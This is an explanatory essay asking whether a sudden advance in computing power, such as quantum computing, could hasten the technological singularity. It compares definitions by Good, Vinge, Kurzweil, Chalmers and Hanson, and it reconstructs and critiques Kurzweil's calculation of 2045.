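# Can a sudden advance in computing power bring the technological singularity forward?

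## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

The technological singularity is a supposed point or period after which machine intelligence drives change faster than people can follow or foresee. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam described a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, the intelligence explosion, in which machines able to design better machines would set off a rapid series of improvements. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" in the 1980s and 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the growth of computing power to derive its best-known date, 2045.

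If a predicted date for the singularity is based on computing power, a much more powerful computer seems bound to move it. Quantum computers raise that expectation more than any other machine. They store information in qubits, physical systems that can hold a combination of 0 and 1, and they can solve certain problems in far fewer steps than ordinary ("classical") computers.

In July 2025, analysts at Bank of America wrote that quantum computing could be the biggest revolution for humanity since the discovery of fire. Fortune (2025) reported that they expected generative AI to speed up work on quantum systems, which "could take AI model training to the level of Artificial Super Intelligence". They did not use the word singularity, but Good's explosion starts from a superintelligent machine. They conceded that no quantum computer had yet solved a useful real-world problem faster than a classical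 one.

The trade site Quantum Zeitgeist went further in *The Compute Singularity and Quantum Computing's Inevitable Role*, an article that seems to date from early 2026. The article treats the singularity as entirely a matter of computation. It claims that classical chips will eventually prove insufficient and that quantum machines will have to take over. It also describes a feedback loop in which AI finds better materials for quantum computers, and better quantum computers train better AI.

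"Singularity" sometimes means something else. Early in 2025, the technology news site OODA Loop relayed a circulating headline, *Quantum Computing Could Achieve Singularity In 2025*. The rest of the headline reads "A ChatGPT Moment", and the text is about whether quantum computing would become common and profitable, as generative AI did after November 2022, not about machines advancing beyond human understanding. The Indonesian university Unesa retold the story, crediting Forbes, in *Komputasi Kuantum Diprediksi Capai Titik Singularitas pada 2025*, a title that changes "could achieve" to "predicted to reach".

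These articles show only that people make the claim. Academics have been making it for longer. *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* (Grabowska and Gunia, 2024) traces it from a 1998 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom through half a dozen later writers.

### The argument in premises

Few of these writers set out their full reasoning. The steps below are a rough reconstruction, each with the test it has to pass.

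1. **The singularity arrives when computing power passes some level.** Whether this is so depends on whose singularity the speaker has in mind, which the next section settles.
2. **Computing power follows a predictable curve.** The test is to rebuild Kurzweil's calculation of 2045 and see what it assumes. The record of earlier dates also bears on how far anyone should trust such a curve.
3. **The new machine jumps ahead on that curve.** Here one has to measure which tasks the machine speeds up, and then convert the gain into years.
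4. **Nothing else holds progress back.** This calls for a look at everything besides computing that AI research needs, and at whether faster computers could start or shorten a self-accelerating process.
5. **So the singularity comes sooner, or has already come.** The second half of this conclusion needs a separate check against what AI systems do now.

The conclusion follows if the first four statements are true. If any of them is false, the new machine has not been shown to hasten a singularity, though one may still happen, even soon.

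The fourth premise usually goes unstated. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) describes optimists as believing that a single computer will match the raw power of a human brain within 20 to 30 years "and that software will not lag far behind". Their case depends heavily on that last clause. By contrast, Grabowska and Gunia recall that when the founders of AI research planned their 1956 Dartmouth workshop, they thought the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they already had.

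The Quantum Zeitgeist article has a different problem, which concerns the third premise. It illustrates its case with Kurzweil's chart of computing growth and suggests that quantum machines may be the only way to stay on the exponential. But Kurzweil's forecast already assumes that new computing paradigms (basic ways of building computers, such as vacuum tubes or integrated circuits) will replace exhausted ones. This is part of his law of accelerating returns, the thesis that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially. A quantum computer would therefore bring his date of 2045 forward only if it pushed computing power above the curve he projected.

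Grabowska and Gunia argue that hopes for quantum superintelligence draw on the mistaken belief that quantum computers can perform hypercomputation, meaning that they can solve problems no ordinary computer could solve even with unlimited time. They find no support for this belief in physics or mathematics. Their objection seems sound, but it applies only to the most extreme version of the claim. A machine that did ordinary AI arithmetic at a thousandth of the cost would satisfy the third premise without any hypercomputation. They also consider simple acceleration, and reply that nothing suggests existing algorithms would become generally intelligent by running faster. That reply relies on the AI of 2024 and may become outdated, unlike the point about hypercomputation.

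### Operations, prices and programs

"Computing power" can mean several different quantities, and a claim about a new machine often starts with one and ends with another.

The simplest term is speed, the number of operations a machine performs per second, where an operation is a step such as multiplying two numbers. AI engineers usually measure it in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. Price-performance is the speed that a fixed sum buys. Suppose a computer does 1,000 operations a second and costs $100. Its price-performance is 10 operations per second per dollar. A second computer that does 3,000 operations a second for $600 is three times as fast but has half the price-performance, since $600 would buy six of the first computer, which together do 6,000 operations a second.

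Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks this measure for GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. It uses theoretical peak speed and purchase price, and leaves out the costs of electricity, cooling and buildings. Leaving these out makes little difference when comparing GPUs with each other, but it would substantially distort a comparison with a quantum processor that must be cooled to near absolute zero.

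Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The uncertainty is wide (36% to 66% a year). Price-performance also grew unevenly, rising by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. The 2025 jump was part of the trend, but seen alone it could have been mistaken for a break with the past.

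Moore's law is the narrower observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It doesn't by itself determine the chip's price or how much useful work it does. Doubling every two years gives a factor of 32 in ten years, about 1,000 in twenty and about a billion in sixty. Quantum Zeitgeist credits Moore's law with a millionfold gain over sixty years at a doubling time of 18 to 24 months, but even the slower rate would give a gain about a thousand times larger. Errors like this are common with exponential growth, so they are worth checking for before accepting any predicted date for the singularity.

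AI uses computers to train models and to run them. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and training compute is the total number of operations it takes. Running a model means using it afterwards to answer questions or do work. If a tiny model takes a million operations to train and 100 to give an answer, a computer that does 1,000 operations a second can train it in about 17 minutes and then give ten answers a second. A computer twice as fast could halve the training time, use twice the training compute in the same time, or give twenty answers a second. A new kind of machine might help with training but be useless for running the model, or the reverse.

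Training compute can also grow without better machines. Quantum Zeitgeist puts its growth for large language models at about fivefold a year. A 49% annual improvement in chip performance per dollar explains only part of that growth. The remaining factor of more than three has to come from bigger budgets, longer training runs or fuller use of the chips.

If a programmer finds a way to train the same model with half the operations, the effect is the same as doubling the hardware. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If hardware becomes four times as powerful and software three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold. Our World in Data therefore warns that hardware figures alone are incomplete.

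The multiplication can also leave a new machine worse than the old one. Suppose the new machine performs ten times as many operations per dollar, but the programs available for it need twenty times as many operations to do the same job. It then does half as much work for the money. The claim depends on the speed-up factor k, which is how many times more of the relevant work the new machine does for the same money. Here k is one half, despite the tenfold gain in operations. For quantum computers, the value of k is still partly hypothetical, because large machines that can correct their own errors "remain a long-term goal", according to the OECD's *How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI*.

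### Three growth curves

The shape of a growth curve determines whether it implies a date for the singularity. Let A be the quantity that grows, such as computing power per dollar. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) classifies growth by how its speed depends on A.

When A grows at a rate proportional to its own size (dA/dt = cA, where c is a constant), growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. When the rate is proportional to A multiplied by its logarithm, growth is double exponential and the doubling time shrinks exponentially. When the rate is proportional to A raised to a power greater than one, growth is hyperbolic.

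The three curves below all start at 1 and reach 2 in year 10. Their formulas are 2^(t/10), 2^(2^(t/10) − 1) and 20/(20 − t), where t is the year.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 20 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | infinite |
| 30 | 8 | 128 | no value |
| 40 | 16 | 32,768 | no value |

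Only the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The double exponential becomes enormous but is still finite in every year. The curves never differ by more than about 6% in the first ten years, so an observer with noisy data from that period could not tell which curve the data followed.

A quantity can reach infinity in finite time if each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ord retells a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computers do the research that makes computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The computers then do research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, and by then speed has doubled infinitely many times.

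Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Something the models leave out would take over first. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) describes one school that expects growth to slow before the critical date and another that expects a transition to some new regime. Other modellers define the singularity as the infinity itself. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) does so because the mathematical meaning is less ambiguous than the alternatives, though it grants that explosive growth need not be hyperbolic.

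Kurzweil preferred the double exponential and, as Ord notes, thought a mathematical singularity unlikely in a finite world. His curve therefore never becomes vertical, in 2045 or any other year. Getting a date from it requires choosing a level of computing power and explaining why that level matters, so the second premise depends on the first.

### Cause, evidence or arrival

Someone who links a new computer to the singularity may mean that the computer will cause it, is a sign that it is approaching, or shows that it has begun. Writers switch between these claims, often within a paragraph, although each needs different support.

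Bank of America's analysts made a causal claim. Supporting it requires showing that superintelligence would come earlier in a future with the machine than in one without it. The premises above are an attempt at that comparison.

A computing advance can be evidence that the singularity is closer than expected without making it come sooner. For judging that evidence, how the machine was developed matters more than how fast it is. Suppose AI systems designed a new quantum processor with hardly any human help. Even if the processor turned out to be useless for AI, it would be evidence that machines had begun to do serious research, which Good's intelligence explosion requires. If physicists had instead developed the same processor through fifteen years of ordinary laboratory work, their success should barely change anyone's estimate of when the singularity will come, because they might well have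 succeeded whether it was five years off or a century off.

Several technology executives claimed in 2026 that the singularity had begun, but judging that claim requires a criterion fixed beforehand. A computing record could meet such a criterion only if the criterion were about computing records. Quantum Zeitgeist says in a single sentence that the singularity may, for some, have already arrived and that it "will not be built on classical computation alone". If it has already arrived, the second claim is wrong, because classical chips were enough.

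## Settling which singularity is meant

The argument's first premise, that the singularity arrives when computing power passes some level, fits some definitions much better than others. Most definitions go back to a handful of texts. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted the definitions into three schools. The accelerating-change school, whose best-known advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself and therefore speeds up. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind from the past. The intelligence-explosion school, which began with Good, holds that minds smarter than any human would use their intelligence to become smarter still.

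### Definitions that start from faster change

The oldest of these texts is *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary that reports von Neumann's conversation. It describes the singularity as something beyond which human affairs, "as we know them, could not continue". The remark takes up one sentence and mentions neither computers nor intelligence. Ulam gives no date for the conversation. He puts the preceding sentence in quotation marks but not this one, so the wording may be his own. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) explained that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline, though he still had time to change it.

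Taken literally, the remark is almost impossible to test. A farmer from 1750 who saw a modern city might reasonably conclude that human affairs as he knew them had already ended. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, quotes a shortened version as von Neumann's own words and takes it to mean that human progress is exponential, a claim that is not in Ulam's sentence. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, is more careful and thinks von Neumann was still talking about normal progress, not superhuman minds.

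Kurzweil defines the singularity as a period when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He bases this on his law of accelerating returns. In his models, the rate at which people replace one fundamental technical approach with another doubles every decade. He infers that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate when he was writing.

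Many changes are irreversible, such as the invention of printing, so this definition depends mostly on how deep the change is. Kurzweil expects it to affect everything from business models to death, and he expects people to be able to live as long as they want, which an observer could check. Growth stays finite on his curve, and he thinks it will only seem like a break in history, and only to people who have not enhanced themselves.

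One of Kurzweil's markers doesn't help, because it depends on how the trend is plotted. He writes that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend turns from barely noticeable to explosive. An exponential curve has no knee, only an apparent bend near the end of the chart, which is usually the present. If someone plots ten doublings on ordinary axes, the curve seems to bend upwards near the tenth. If they plot twenty, it seems to bend near the twentieth and looks flat at the tenth.

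Kurzweil's book also defines the singularity as the culmination of a merger between human thinking and technology, after which nobody can distinguish human from machine. It predicts that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 will be about a billion times all the human intelligence of Kurzweil's day. Either the merger or the period of rapid change could happen without the other. Machines might transform medicine and industry within a decade while people remained entirely biological, or people might adopt brain implants so gradually over several centuries that no generation noticed a sudden change.

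Both of Kurzweil's versions need more than computing power. He gives one chapter to matching the brain's computational capacity and another to reproducing its software, which he hopes to do by reverse-engineering the brain. A merger also needs a physical connection between brains and machines, which depends largely on biology and surgery.

The economist Robin Hanson defines a singularity by economic growth, without reference to minds or the human condition. His *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) divides economic history into eras of hunting, farming and industry, each with a roughly steady doubling time. Each switch to a new era raised the growth rate enormously and took less time than the economy had previously needed to double. Hanson calls these switches singularities, and the Industrial Revolution was one. Another of similar size would cut the world economy's doubling time from about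 fifteen years to weeks or months. He thinks the most likely cause would be machines that can replace human workers wholesale, because factories can make machines much faster than families can raise and educate people.

This is the easiest version to test, because statistical offices publish the figures. A fifteen-year doubling time means growth of just under 5% a year. Even a boom that lifted growth to 10% would leave the doubling time above seven years, far too long to count as a new mode in Hanson's sense.

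### Definitions that start from a superhuman mind

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines and set off an intelligence explosion, in which human intelligence "would be left far behind".

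Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is stricter than his argument requires. A machine that was superhuman at designing machines but hopeless at poetry would not meet the definition, which covers *all* human intellectual activities, but it could still start the explosion. (Good thought facility with language would be essential, partly so that a human instructor could teach the machine quickly.) Anyone watching for Good's singularity should therefore watch how well machines do AI research, rather than whether they have every human skill, because the loop of machines designing better machines might be well under way before they do.

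Hardware matters a lot in Good's account. He expected electronic pulses to be perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, but he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably still have to do an enormous number of things at once, as the brain does. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, he thought it fairly probable that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. If so, more computing power could take a machine from human-level intellect to ultraintelligence. But Good thought people would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both.

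Forethought's more recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the loop might need no new hardware. It distinguishes three types of explosion by what AI has to improve. In a software intelligence explosion, AI-driven improvements to software are enough for rapid and accelerating progress. An AI-technology explosion also requires AI to improve chip designs, and a full-stack explosion requires it to improve chip production too. Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest time lags, since it involves training new models, whereas chip production involves building new factories. Faster computers would presumably help in all three cases, but anyone waiting for a new kind of computer as the sign of Good's explosion could miss one that ran on ordinary chips.

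Vinge accepts Good's runaway but allows more ways for it to begin. Superhuman intelligence might come from computers, from large networks together with their users, from computer interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, or from biological improvement of the human brain. He says the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. In another version of the essay, he adds that the biological route also depends on it, indirectly.

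Vinge calls the event a singularity because "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He supports this by comparing humans with other animals. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which tries out possibilities in the real world, while humans can try them out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argues that minds that ran such mental experiments much faster than people do would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals.

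Vinge did not think hardware alone would produce a human-equivalent machine. He thought it foolish to expect one before computers matched the power of the brain, but he also expected the software to take many false starts. The machine would therefore probably arrive only when hardware was well beyond the brain's power. Nobody knew how powerful the brain was. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at which some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others suspected they fell short by a factor of up to ten billion.

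Vinge also described how his singularity might never happen. Engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing computers, performance would level off early in the 2000s, and the world would be left with some very powerful machines that never "woke up". His scenarios with and without a singularity both include very powerful computers, so a record-breaking processor is not enough by itself to tell which one is unfolding.

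### Faster minds and better minds

More computing power most directly makes a program run faster, and several of these authors disagree about how much speed matters. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. In a speed explosion, as in Solomonoff's example, human-level AI systems design ever faster processors for themselves. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. Chalmers points out that either could happen without the other.

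He gives an example in which speed and intelligence increase together. Each machine takes two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. For an outside observer, each round takes half as long as the one before, so eight rounds take just under four years. The last machine is then 256 times as fast as the first, but only about 2.1 times as intelligent. If only speed had increased, the machine produced after those four years would be no more intelligent than the first, but it would do a day's thinking in under six minutes. Reaching 2.1 times the first machine's intelligence without any gain in speed would take sixteen years.

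Chalmers stipulates that extra speed with no other relevant change does not count as extra intelligence. Vinge makes nearly the same distinction. He calls a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weakly superhuman". At a million times human speed, such a mind would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds. He uses "strong superhumanity" for something more than speed, and asks whether a thousand years of living as a dog would ever add up to a human insight.

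This distinction gives the best case for computing power acting alone. Suppose somebody already has a program that thinks as well as a person. A computer a thousand times faster would immediately make it a weakly superhuman mind, with no further discovery needed. If nobody has such a program, the same computer would only run existing programs faster. One new computer also provides only one increase in speed, whereas Chalmers's speed explosion needs a series of increases, each arriving sooner than the last.

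Chalmers uses "singularity" only for the intelligence explosion. He notes that people also use the word loosely, for rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences, and strictly, for speed and intelligence going to infinity. He defines three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argues that AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it.

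Chalmers also thought that software was the biggest obstacle to AI, so extrapolating hardware trends was a poor guide to timing. In 2010 he could say that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, likewise suspected that AI was a software problem "that will require new insight". These judgements now look weaker, because much of the progress since 2010 has come from training with far more computing power. The distinction between speed and intelligence has held up better, because it doesn't depend on whether hardware or software was holding researchers back at the time.

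### A test for each definition

Most of these authors did not write down a test, so the ones below are reconstructions from their definitions.

| Version | What would have to be observed | Could more computing power alone bring it about? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reports him | Human affairs cease to continue in any familiar form; he offers no measure of this | Unclear, since the remark names no cause beyond technology in general |
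| Good: intelligence explosion | Machines design better machines over repeated rounds, until they far surpass the best human minds | No. It might carry a human-level machine past human level, but someone has to build that machine first |
| Vinge: event horizon | An intelligence greater than human exists, by any of the four routes, and forecasting methods that used to work stop working | No. Hardware is necessary for most routes, but he describes a future with powerful hardware and no singularity |
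| Kurzweil: irreversible change | Technology changes the basic conditions of life within a short period, including how long people live | Only in part. Computing power sets his date, but the changes also need software and biology |
| Kurzweil: merger | Most human thinking takes place in nonbiological parts of people's minds | No. It needs working connections between brains and machines |
| Chalmers: speed explosion | AI systems design faster processors, and each round takes less time than the one before | No, although with human-level AI in hand a faster machine would shorten the next round |
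| Chalmers: intelligence explosion | AI+ appears, and AI++ follows within decades | No. He does not count speed as intelligence |
| Hanson: new growth mode | World output doubles in weeks or months, and keeps doing so | No. The computers would also have to be able to do most human work |

None of the versions supports the first premise as it stands. Kurzweil's period of irreversible change comes closest, because he uses computing power to date that period. For Good, Chalmers and Hanson, the effect of computing power depends on what someone manages to do with it, so a claim about their singularities has to include a step about software.

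### Kurzweil's trend and Good's loop

Popular articles often conflate Kurzweil's singularity with Good's, attaching Kurzweil's date to Good's dramatic scenario. The two differ in what would cause them and in how their dates could be estimated.

Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with lily pads on a lake. The pads double in number every few days, and the lake's owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1% of the water. Seven doublings later they cover all of it and the fish are dead. The owner could have predicted the date long in advance by counting the pads twice. Kurzweil treats computing in the same way. He measures the doubling time, chooses a level that matters and works out the year computing will reach it. He calculates the date of 2045 by the same method with more steps.

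Good's singularity begins when a machine becomes skilled enough at designing machines, and a graph of computing power doesn't show when that will be. Yudkowsky compares the strong form of the idea to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is even slightly below one, the chain dies out. A research programme just short of that threshold could look much like one far below it. A new algorithm might also carry a programme across the threshold in a year when computers hardly improved.

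The other difference is the kind of feedback involved. Good's explosion is a loop in which machines take over the design of their successors. Kurzweil's acceleration has a milder feedback, in which people use each generation of tools to build the next, and this could continue with humans in charge throughout. Kurzweil does discuss runaway AI and expects machine intelligence to become enormously powerful, but his curve would reach its target level in 2045 even if no AI system ever designed another.

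The two accounts can conflict. Yudkowsky argues that the milder claims of his three schools support one another, but that the strong ones contradict each other. Extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the world of 2099 contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, under which progress would run at the speed of transistors and outpace the old trend. It also contradicts the strong event-horizon claim that nobody can predict what such minds would do. If Good is right about the loop and it starts before 2045, Kurzweil's trend stops being a reliable guide before the date he forecasts for the singularity.

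A new computer would therefore bring Kurzweil's singularity forward only if it lifted computing power per dollar above his projected curve and kept it there, and Good's only if it helped somebody build a better designer of AI systems. A machine could easily do one without the other. Cheap hardware that ran existing programs faster might exceed Kurzweil's curve without making those programs any better at research, while a specialised machine too expensive to affect the curve might speed up the one calculation that AI designers were waiting for.

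### Is the word too vague to test?

A sceptic can object that "the singularity" has too many definitions to be a prediction. The reference page on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people interested in AI risk, gives the term a range of meanings, from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The neuroscientist and futurist Anders Sandberg found nine meanings in *An Overview of Models of Technological Singularity* (2010). They include Yudkowsky's three, a shift to new forms of social organisation, a crisis brought on by growing complexity, and progress that becomes infinite in finite time. Sandberg also surveyed mathematical models of the singularity and found that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. This result is substantial, but several of the nine meanings are not about growth.

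The objection is right about how people often use the word. If by 2040 AI systems did nearly all AI research and far outperformed the best human researchers, Good's followers could reasonably say that his intelligence explosion had happened. But if the world economy was doubling every ten years and hardly anyone had a brain implant, neither Hanson's new growth mode nor Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines would have arrived. A forecaster who had predicted "the singularity" without defining it and a sceptic who had said it would never come could then both claim to have been right.

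But in the same example, once the forecaster says whose singularity they mean, the facts of 2040 settle most of the dispute. The term's many meanings are a reason to ask which one is meant. They would be a reason to dismiss the whole subject only if the individual versions were also untestable.

They vary in this respect. Hanson's needs only economic statistics. Good's and Chalmers's depend on comparing the intelligence of very different systems, and Chalmers acknowledges that someone might deny that intelligence is a single thing or that anyone can measure it. He at first assumes that some measure exists, and leaves for later the question of how the argument could do without one. Performance is easier to compare, and for Muehlhauser (2012) an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. "Vastly" is vague, so some cases would be borderline,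 but others would be clear, such as an AI system that surpassed Einstein by as much as Einstein surpassed a mouse.

Vinge's version is harder to test. Forecasts often fail, so a run of failures does not show that an intelligence beyond human understanding has arrived. The claim Yudkowsky attributes to this school, that the future after such minds is absolutely unpredictable, also seems too strong. He illustrates it with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves nobody could predict without playing at its level. But a weak player who cannot guess its moves can still predict that it will win. Vinge's other condition, the existence of a greater-than-human intelligence, is easier to check, and a practical test would probably have to rely on it.

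Defining the singularity is not the same as forecasting it. Yudkowsky makes this complaint about an old FAQ from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. The FAQ defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He asks what would follow if that were true. The definition is also impractical, since nobody could identify the fastest moment until some time after it had passed.

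A forecast also needs a deadline. Without one, the claim that Good's explosion will happen can never be proved false, even though it could still come true. Chalmers puts the arrival of human-level AI "within centuries", unless a disaster or a deliberate ban stops the research, so no living reader will see his deadline pass. Kurzweil named a year, so people alive today will be able to check his forecast.

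## Rebuilding Kurzweil's calculation of 2045

Kurzweil published most of the reasoning behind 2045 before the 2005 book that made the date famous. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) set out a theory of how technologies succeed one another, a small mathematical model, and a formula fitted to a century of computers. In the 2005 book, he chose the threshold that this growth would reach in 2045.

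### How one technology replaces another

In Kurzweil's account, a single technology improves along an S-curve. Progress is slow at first, then rapid, and levels off as engineers approach the limits of the method. He accepts that this happens to every method, including the shrinking of transistors behind Moore's law. His thesis is that as the curve flattens, research money moves to a different method, which by then usually has some minor use.

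Kurzweil (2020) gives the example of vacuum tubes in *celebrating*, a page for the book's fifteenth anniversary. Engineers kept shrinking the tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller without losing the vacuum. Transistors, which already had a niche in portable radios, then took over. Suppose each method improves a thousandfold over twenty years and then stops. Three such methods in succession give a billionfold improvement in sixty years.

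Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical machines like those used for the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century by the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but his points curved upwards. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2001.

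Moore's law covers only the last of the five paradigms, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. He thought the sixth would obviously be circuits built in three dimensions, like the brain, instead of on flat chips. By 2005 he was calling this three-dimensional molecular computing, with carbon nanotubes as the most likely material. This shift has not happened as he described. The chips used to train AI models today are still integrated circuits, though manufacturers now stack some of their memory in layers.

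The 2001 essay includes quantum computing among several technologies that could keep the growth going. Kurzweil expected less of it in the 2005 book, where he thought that even a machine with hundreds of entangled qubits (qubits whose states are linked) would remain suited only to certain problems. He also warned that each extra qubit might make the engineering exponentially harder, which would cancel the exponential gain in power. He never relied on quantum computers to reach the singularity, though they are the machines people most often link to it.

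### The model line by line

The 2001 essay contains a model of why computing speeds up, with three quantities that change over time: computing power per unit of cost (V), the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W), and the amount people spend on computing (N). The Cs are constants.

The model begins with **V = C1 × W**, which makes computing power per dollar (V) proportional to knowledge (W). Kurzweil calls this conservative because separate inventions usually multiply each other's effects. If a new circuit doubles a computer's speed and a new processor layout triples it, a machine with both is six times as fast.

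Next comes **W = C2 × ∫V dt**. Knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power, because engineers use today's computers to design better ones. Combining the two lines gives dW/dt = C1 × C2 × W. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, and computing power grows with it. This is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. (Strictly, the integral starts with no knowledge at all, in which case nothing ever grows, so the model also needs some initial stock.)

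A fixed doubling time did not match Kurzweil's data, so he added spending and let it grow exponentially. Knowledge now accumulates according to **W = C2 × ∫(N × V) dt**, which gives dW/dt = C1 × C2 × N × W. The growth rate of knowledge is therefore C1 × C2 × N, and it rises exponentially because N does. If g is the growth rate of spending, and W0 and N0 are the starting values, the solution is

W = W0 × exp[(C1 × C2 × N0 / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)]

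This is a double exponential. If knowledge is doubling every eight years at the start and spending doubles every ten, then after ten years knowledge is doubling every four years, and after twenty, every two. The double exponential comes entirely from the assumption that spending grows exponentially, because the doubling time would stay constant if spending did.

Kurzweil prints a different solution, V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), and calls it a double exponential. It isn't one. The two exponents multiply, so the expression reduces to a constant raised to the power t². That grows faster than an exponential, but its doubling time shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. This looks like a slip in the algebra, since his assumptions do lead to a double exponential. The formula he fits to the historical data is also a true double exponential:

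calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The slip doesn't affect his projections, which use the fitted formula. A more serious problem is that the formula and the model together imply far too little growth in spending. The growth rate of computing power rises 3.4-fold in a century under the formula, and the model makes that rate proportional to spending, so spending should have risen 3.4-fold too. Yet Kurzweil describes an industry that grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars of annual revenue. If money had produced knowledge as the model assumes, computing would have accelerated far more than it did. Improvements may have become harder to find, which the model doesn't account for. Either way, the model gives little independent reason to extend the formula beyond the past data it was fitted to.

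### From one brain to all of them

Kurzweil based his target level of computing power on the human brain. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 (20 million billion) calculations per second.

In 2005 he instead asked how much computing it would take to reproduce what one part of the brain does, and scaled that up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that the image-processing layer of the retina detects edges and movements ten million times a second. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that layer, so matching the whole brain would take roughly 10^14 instructions a second. Scaling up a simulation of part of the hearing system also gave about 10^14, and scaling up one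 of part of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, gave 10^15.

Kurzweil chose 10^16 to be cautious. In *So what is the singularity?*, a dialogue written to explain the book, Kurzweil (2005) acknowledges that some estimates are 100 times lower. He also thought that copying a particular person's mind might require simulating individual neurons in detail, which would raise the figure to about 10^19.

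These estimates assume that the rest of the brain takes about as much computing power to imitate, per gram or per neuron, as the few parts that engineers had studied. The highest estimate is also 100,000 times the lowest. Kurzweil argues that even if his figure were a thousand times too low, the singularity would come only about eight years later. But that delay depends on computing power growing as fast as he predicts. At 50% a year, a thousandfold increase would take seventeen years.

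AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the rest of the calculation from the book. AI Impacts is a research project that studies forecasts about AI. The table below follows this reconstruction and adds the multiplication.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | Kurzweil's estimate | 10^16 calculations per second |
| All living people | 10^16 × 10 billion people | 10^26 |
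| What $1,000 buys in the early 2030s | Projection | 10^17 |
| Yearly spending on computing by 2030 | Projection, up from $100 billion in 2005 | $1 trillion, or a billion lots of $1,000 |
| Computing power built per year in the early 2030s | 10^17 × 1 billion | 10^26, equal to all living people |
| What $1,000 buys in the mid-2040s | Projection | 10^26 |
| Computing power built per year in the mid-2040s | 10^26 × 1 billion | 10^35, a billion times all living people |

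The multiplication is correct, but the two projected prices are hard to reconcile. Computing power per dollar would have to double every five and a half months to go from 10^17 to 10^26 in about fourteen years. The 2001 formula gives a doubling time of eight to ten months for that period and doesn't reach 10^26 until late 2048.

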